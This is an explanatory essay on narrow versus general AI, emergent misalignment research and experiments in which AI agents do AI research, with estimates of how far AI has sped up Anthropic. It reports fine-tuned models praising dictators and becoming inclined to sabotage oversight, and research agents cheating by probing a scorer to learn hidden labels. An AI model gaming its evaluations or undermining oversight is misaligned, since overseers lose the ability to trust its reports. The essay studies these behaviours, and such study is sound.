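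Cheng and colleagues think that training mostly changes which strategies a model chooses from those it already has. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and sorted them by method. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different methods per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a method that was missing from the original model's 16 attempts, though some of those methods might have appeared in a larger sample. If Cheng and colleagues are right, mathematics training helps on tasks where the favoured strategies work and hurts on tasks that need a strategy it has suppressed.

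Skills seem to spread more readily between tasks that call for similar working habits. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large open model on 1,700 coding tasks made by Surge AI, the data company where they work. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one, which involves building complete software systems that might take experts up to 400 hours, it finished five of 20 projects, up from one. The original model had often failed by a small margin, such as by missing one requirement, and the researchers concluded that the training had taught it "a way of finishing work". They also cite an earlier experiment in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

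*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. Training it only on command-line sessions raised its score for predicting responses in search tasks from 20.2 to 32.0. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four subjects. In nine of twelve pairings, training on one subject improved the accuracy that the researchers could guarantee on the other. Training on mathematics helped with all three other subjects, but very little carried over to writing database queries.

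Self-improvement loops depend on tasks with reliable automatic checks, which may limit how far their gains spread. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) made a controlled comparison between training on such tasks and training on open-ended conversation with a learned judge. The conversation training also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training on automatically checked tasks improved reasoning, but its benefit to conversation levelled off much earlier.

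The models in all these experiments had already learned from a vast range of text. Narrow training brought out more of what they had learned in some areas and less in others. None of the experiments turned a system that could handle only one subject into one that could handle most subjects.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks, even when it doesn't make the model better at them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

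*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

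In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. In another experiment, closer to what happens in a self-improvement loop, models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They did not become malicious in general, but they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

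Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in fine-tuned models. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and narrow training on bad examples makes a malicious one more active. Training on only about 200 harmless examples reversed the change in the model trained on insecure code.

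Nadaf found a similar structure in a 14-billion-weight model that had not yet been fine-tuned to misbehave. Blocking it throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The original control failed in this model, because the security-course version of the code led to at least as many misaligned answers as the plain version. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

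Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely a model's internal representation of each test question resembled its representation of the training examples. The closer the resemblance, the worse the answers became after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. Rewriting the bad advice as code, or the insecure code as advice, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. These results make the effect look more like ordinary generalisation, which weakens with distance, than like the model adopting a new character.

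Other evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but most of this quick recovery disappeared once the researchers corrected for a difference in length between the good and bad examples. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The most susceptible model averaged 0.565 and the least susceptible 0.001, with no clear relation to size. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although it made discrimination more common. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled.

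Emergent misalignment is good evidence that training in one domain can change a model's behavior in another, at least in some models. But it does little to show that a narrow system can become general, because GPT-4o could already write about robbing a bank, and the training changed how readily it did so.

### AI research as the critical domain

A builder doesn't need the skills of the thing it builds. The programmers who made AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol. Similarly, a system that knew a lot about training neural networks but nothing about law might build one that was good at law. AI R&D is therefore the narrow domain that matters most for this question, because it can produce a general system.

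The builder would need a way to tell whether its successor was improving at subjects the builder didn't understand. This is easy in the first stage of training, because a program can measure how well a model predicts the next word of a contract or a medical paper without understanding either. The same score works for every subject that people write about. Post-training is harder, because someone or something has to decide which legal advice is good. The builder could use existing exams, ask people or train separate judges, but the successor would then be only as reliable as those judges.

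Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* gives the best-known version of this argument. He describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, and argues that AI could transform the world without being generally intelligent, because "something narrower" would be enough. Developers could train separate AIs to write papers, criticise designs or look for errors, and then train "manager" AIs to divide up the work. He wrote in 2021 that AI wasn't setting off runaway progress because people still had to supply many of the ideas, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI could do everything needed to invent better AI and make more copies, that limit would disappear. It would be enough for the systems to be as good as people at making more of them, even if they didn't redesign themselves.

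*Weak point in "most important century"* identifies the weakest point in his own argument as the assumption that AI could automate "everything" research requires. AI might automate only 99% of it. If the remaining 1% also took up 1% of the time, Amdahl's law would allow progress to become at most 100 times faster. That would still be a large speedup, but the remaining tasks could easily take more than 1% of the time, and people would still be involved in the research.

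AI research is also probably not a narrow task. A researcher reads papers, notices what nobody has tried, chooses a problem, proposes explanations, designs experiments and decides whether to believe the results. Someone also has to divide the compute between rival projects and abandon the ones that aren't working. Little of this is specific to AI. A system that could do all of it well could probably do useful work in biology or economics after some reading, and it would already be close to general by the definition used here.

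AI research is narrower than most sciences in some ways. Its experiments run on computers and produce numerical results, with no lab work to do or patients to recruit. A machine also needn't work as a human researcher does. Architecture search found good network designs by trial and error, without research taste. A narrow system that can build AI is most plausible where this kind of search can replace judgement, and least plausible where the hard part is deciding what to measure.

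Nobody has yet demonstrated a narrow system building a general one. Even the agents now used for AI research run on broad language models, so their abilities are probably not as narrow as the job they have been given.

### Many narrow services

The engineer Eric Drexler has questioned whether general ability needs to belong to any single system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers a bounded result for some task, such as translating a document, with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler argues that a translation service could use broad knowledge of the world to far surpass human translators without having any aim beyond the translation.

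The collection of services gains general ability because one of its services is developing new ones. Suppose a wind-farm operator wants software that recognises a cracked turbine blade by its sound, and no existing service can do this. One service collects recordings, another designs and trains a model, a third tests it, and the operator has a new tool by the end of the week. None of those services can do the others' jobs, but if the collection can build a tool for almost any request, it is general in the sense that matters to its customers. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that the C in "comprehensive AI services" serves the same purpose as the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

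The services that develop AI can also improve one another, so Drexler calls the automation of research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, one in which agents that rewrite themselves have no natural role. The system that improves itself is then the whole stock of AI technology, spread over many programs and perhaps many companies, so there is no single program whose old and new versions someone could compare. In the wind-farm example, the collection of services gained an ability even though none of the original services had changed.

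This model relies heavily on a co-ordinator to turn a vague request into separate tasks, give each to a suitable service and notice when the combined result makes no sense. If an AI manager does this across every field, it begins to look like the general system that the model was supposed to do without. If people do it, the collection of services is less independent, but they can still steer it. Drexler expects human goals to guide the work, and argues that people can guide and monitor AI research without slowing it, because they don't have to take part in every step.

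AI has only partly developed in the way he expected. Developers do build agents as products and connect them to specialised tools, but they usually build them around one broad language model rather than a collection of narrow ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses large groups of agents as one possible path to superintelligence, but that path starts from human-level general AI, so it doesn't show that narrow parts would be enough to build general AI in the first place.

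### The case for staying narrow

Sceptics argue that a narrow optimiser has neither a reason nor the means to leave its domain. AlphaZero gets no reward for learning chemistry, and it couldn't use chemistry to choose a better move. In a network of fixed size, storing chemistry would also leave less room for chess. Much of this case comes from Drexler himself, who argues that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, that pressure to perform well tends to sharpen a system's focus, and that not every goal gives a system reason to seek wider powers.

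This argument seems decisive against the idea that a system like AlphaZero could become general by getting better at its game. It is weaker against language models, where training on one task can change behaviour that has no bearing on that task. Qwen got better at programming while it practised mathematics, although nobody rewarded it for programming. GPT-4o began praising dictators after it was trained to write insecure code, although the praise did not help it write that code. Both changes were side effects of using the same weights for everything.

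The argument leaves open two possibilities. A narrow system designed to build AI could build a general successor without leaving its domain or having goals outside it. General ability could also come from many services, each of which keeps to its own task.

Someone would normally have to ask for a general system and pay for the compute, but one might appear by accident if training on many subjects made a system better at its specialty. Suppose a company tells a system to build the best possible AI researcher and lets it choose the training data. Practice at office work has made one model better at coding, and practice at conversation has made others better at reasoning. If the system kept whatever data raised the researcher's score, it might therefore keep adding subjects and produce a general system, although the company had asked only for an AI researcher.

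## Experiments in which AI does AI research

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research in experiments, but the experiments differ in how much people decide beforehand. At one extreme, people pick the problem, supply working code and write the test that defines "better". At the other, the AI gets a budget and a question, or has to find the question too. The more the AI has to decide, the more it needs research taste, which is skill at choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and judging which results to trust.

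### Making a given program faster

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. Its staff give Claude code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists average speedups of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 that November, and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

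The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic points out, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Engineers have already spent years improving the code for real training runs, and the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training is probably a better guide to how much can still be saved there. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

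People can set the goal but leave more of the method to the AI. In PostTrainBench, an agent must fine-tune a small open model to do as well as possible on a given benchmark. Clark reports that by April 2026 the best agents averaged 25% to 28%, while the versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51%. Those developers include some of the best researchers in the field, so their results are much harder to match than a few hours of one person's work.

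### Open problems with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an unsolved problem in AI safety, namely how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are, and a small model teaching a larger one is a convenient stand-in. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion weights as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using the teacher's unreliable labels. Each method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it recovered:

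(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A result of 0.23 then means the student reaches about 65%, and a result of 0.97 means it reaches just over 79%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents came up with the ideas, designed the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

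The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. They started from the researchers' code, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes their five days of work as in addition to the researchers' seven. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Some agents cheated by changing the answer to a single question, resubmitting, and learning the correct label from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks they found.

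The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. The best one also helped with checking mathematics and computer code, but another helped only with mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they set it up badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

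Besides setting the problem, people gave each agent in the most successful run a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the idea to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small open model. Each method ran for about half an hour on one chip and was then scored on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

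The best method closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. In all ten cases, the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks was important because agents that worked with only one found methods that did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the people covered, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not see how their ideas performed and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

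In this project, unlike in the earlier one, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. The agents in this project began by reading a survey of published methods, which may have served the same purpose as the directions assigned in the earlier project. They mostly proposed variations on known methods, and on the flattery task 98% of the proposals followed a single published approach.

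In one part of this study, a model came close to helping build its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The scores probably overstate how well Sonnet 5 did, because they come from the same automated audit it was optimising against. They also cover only those ten faults. People had chosen the faults, built the audit and already given the early version some safety training.

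### Choosing which experiments to run

Agents that can test an idea with little time or compute can make up for poor choices by trying many ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure the quality of the choices themselves by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test decides which experiment to run and what to conclude from it, but can't write or run any experiment code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results, so a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer.

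The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each allows 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

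Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. Because there are only eight tasks, the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months.

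The multiplier measures only how soon a model matches a result, so going further doesn't raise it. The models' final scores have improved more steadily, doubling relative to the expert every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models therefore reach an expert's standard much sooner, but their lead in final results is growing more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published components. A smaller number altered a component, and none contained a newly invented component. The experts didn't invent any either, so this may reflect the limits of 40 hours on one chip more than a weakness specific to AI. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs,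 then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Real research seldom comes with such a clear score. In altered versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The models usually built their own test, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

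### Choosing the next step in real work

Anthropic has tested Claude models for similar judgement, using its staff's everyday work. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude went in a wrong direction and later corrected it. The models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

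Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, which made it easier for a model to do better. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those figures held for all research decisions, over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be weak for the better model to win more than half the time.

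The results still show progress, because later models did better on the same 129 moments. But nobody carried out the suggestions, so a win means that a judge given the session's outcome rated the suggestion as better. A researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know whether the current plan is good, so they can't use the model's advice only when the plan is bad.

### Questions without a ready score

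In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced a test they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

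They did this for two papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a table of data no longer resembles what a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and separate money for chips. The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the second 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". One author called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre".

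The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The team also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to its own early ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when those ideas produced bad results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial data, abandoned them all within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. An AI reviewer built into the system repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started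 over. Both finished having spent less than half of the $3,000.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will come soon. They have released much of the material so that other experts can judge it. The scores were also low enough that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

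*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) leaves even the choice of question to the agents. Two AI reviewers gave the five resulting papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, rating them highly for correctness but poorly for novelty and clarity. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design, which suggests the agents had picked fairly safe questions.

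How far to trust AI reviewers is uncertain. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can tell a good research proposal from a poor one. Ten AI safety researchers rated proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. At first they agreed with researchers outside their pair only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, and counting only the ratings they felt strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that experienced researchers would pick the higher-rated proposal 77% of the time.

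The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models most affected by the order tended to score worse on the benchmark.

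*TASTE* measures agreement with a few researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of AI research with what researchers went on to publish. The models often arrived at the same problems and motivations as the human papers, but much less often at the same concrete approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. However, this measure gives no credit for a good idea that nobody else published.

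### How all these results can be true

Newer models tend to do better, but that doesn't explain why the results differ so much, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, took part in four of the experiments.

| Experiment | What people had already decided | How Claude Opus 4.8 did |
|---|---|---|
| Ten alignment failures | The behaviour to fix and the benchmarks | Beat the best untested human idea in all seven comparisons |
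| TasteVal | The problem and the score | Multiplier of 0.84, roughly level with the best expert |
| TASTE | The proposals to choose between | No better than chance |
| Shadow evaluations | The research question | Both papers rejected |

Opus 4.8 did well when it could test an idea and see a score, and badly when it had to judge an idea's worth without a score. Suppose one idea in 50 works. An agent that tries 150 ideas against a reliable test has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, even if it picks them at random. If it has to commit to one idea without testing any, a random choice works 2% of the time. A judge as weak as the best model in *TASTE* would improve those odds only slightly. An agent with a good test can therefore beat experienced researchers even if it is no better than they are at judging ideas.

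Wen and colleagues go further and question whether research needs taste at all, if taste only means picking directions that turn out well. A varied enough set of attempts might find those directions anyway. That seems plausible for experiments that take half an hour on one chip, but much less so for a training run that takes months.

The experiments also test different kinds of taste. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. *TasteVal* measures only tactical taste. The same split has appeared in political science, where *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

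Even tactical taste seems to depend on circumstances. The agents in the shadow evaluations chose reasonable ideas at first but later failed to notice that a whole line of work had gone wrong. An agent with a score can easily tell when it has stopped improving. Without a score, it has to decide whether a disappointing result means that the idea is bad, the experiment was too small or the question needs restating.

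### Closing the loop without people

Clark thinks AI could advance itself without much originality. He argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make systems larger, see what breaks and fix it. AI is already good at much of that work. He thinks there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

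The experiments support part of this argument. When people supply a problem and a sound test, agents can now do most of the remaining work, and Sonnet 5 did so on a model stronger than itself. But someone still has to decide what to test and notice when the test has stopped measuring what matters. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good evaluations. The agents' record of exploiting scores suggests this work will be hard to hand over to them.

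Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much AI companies' progress depends on the kind of open-ended research their agents failed at. If it depends very little on such research, people's remaining role could shrink quickly. That role might also shrink if training on problems with clear scores improved models' judgement on problems without them, but according to a forum post about *TASTE*, it is uncertain how well such judgement would carry over.

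Jaffe and Sherburn used Cunningham and colleagues' economic model to calculate how much people's remaining role could matter. In that model, the loop keeps accelerating by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15%. Staff reports had implied only about 9%. Better choice of experiments also makes the same chips yield more progress, and in *TasteVal* this second benefit has recently grown by about 15% per point.

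If the same trend held in real frontier research and AI did all the work, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Experiments already use most of the compute at AI companies, so on these figures the loop probably would not sustain itself while a third of spending still went to people.

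## How much AI has sped up AI companies

In a test such as *TasteVal*, researchers can give two models the same task and budget and see which gets further. A company can't repeat last year without AI to compare the results, so estimates of how much AI has sped up real development rely on indirect evidence. The easiest evidence to collect is a count of what the AI does, and Anthropic has published several such counts.

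### Code, surveys and shares of the work

Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. The share had passed 80% by May 2026, and in a securities filing that October, Anthropic put it at over 90% for September. Anthropic also reports that daily code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. In the filing, the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times.

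Claude's share of a company's code is a poor measure of how much faster the company works, because Claude could write 90% of the code while the company produced no more than before. The share also has little room left to rise, even if output grows several times over. If engineers kept typing as much code as they did in 2024, Claude's share would be 87.5% at eight times the 2024 output and about 98% at 45 times.

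Output per engineer is more informative, but it measures quantity. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When code takes little effort to produce, people ask for code they would never have written by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. By Anthropic's account, it would not otherwise have been done, so the fixes made the system more reliable but didn't save anyone four years of work.

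Writing code is also only part of research. Suppose it makes up half of the work behind a result, and the other half (choosing experiments, interpreting them, talking to colleagues) stays the same. Under a Cobb–Douglas formula, eight times as much code would yield √8, or about 2.8, times as much research, and 45 times as much code would yield 6.7 times as much. If code can't substitute for the other half at all, AI could at most double people's output, by freeing the time they used to spend coding.

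Staff estimates can, in principle, cover all of a person's work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic considered this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic valued its AI as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, provided little evidence.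 The sample was small, the framing and answer options were poor, and METR's previous research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed measuring how much of its AI R&D is done by AI. It estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If the work Claude led took no human time and everything else went at its old pace, staff would get about 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if supervising Claude takes a lot of time.

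### METR's assessment

None of these counts measures how fast the models themselves are improving. METR tried to estimate that in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff.

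Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

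The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since, and included models Anthropic has not released.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
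| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

This kind of index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so adding other companies' models can change every score. According to METR, the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Since 1.4 lies outside the main analysis's 95% interval, the choice of models and methods matters more here than statistical noise.

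Some of the rise may also have come from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. In that case, progress would still have sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

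All these figures describe progress on well-specified tasks with clear answers. AI agents also do their best research on such tasks, so AI may speed up research less in work that has no easy way to score results. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

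AI probably mattered less when the acceleration began. METR thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and it attributed those gains to human research. Even in October, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

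Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

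The missing evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers are therefore relying on the judgement of a small team that saw more than they can. The team disclosed that one member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

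The estimate was higher than some informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see its unredacted version.

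A model's ability depends on how much compute is used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and compute still does, software has to contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. Software therefore has to improve three times as fast as before. If software used to contribute two units and compute one, doubling the total from three to six would require five units from software, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

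To get from software to researchers, Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute are about equally important:

software progress = (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling software progress takes four times as much labour (2²) and tripling it takes nine times as much (3²), which is where the range of four to nine comes from.

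Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner at double the pace. The help from AI therefore has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra thinks the gain in labour might need to be about tenfold after several months, though it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic staff now informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

A tenfold gain means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. This is worth much more than a staff ten times as large, because people in large teams get in each other's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up as much by hiring, however many people it added.

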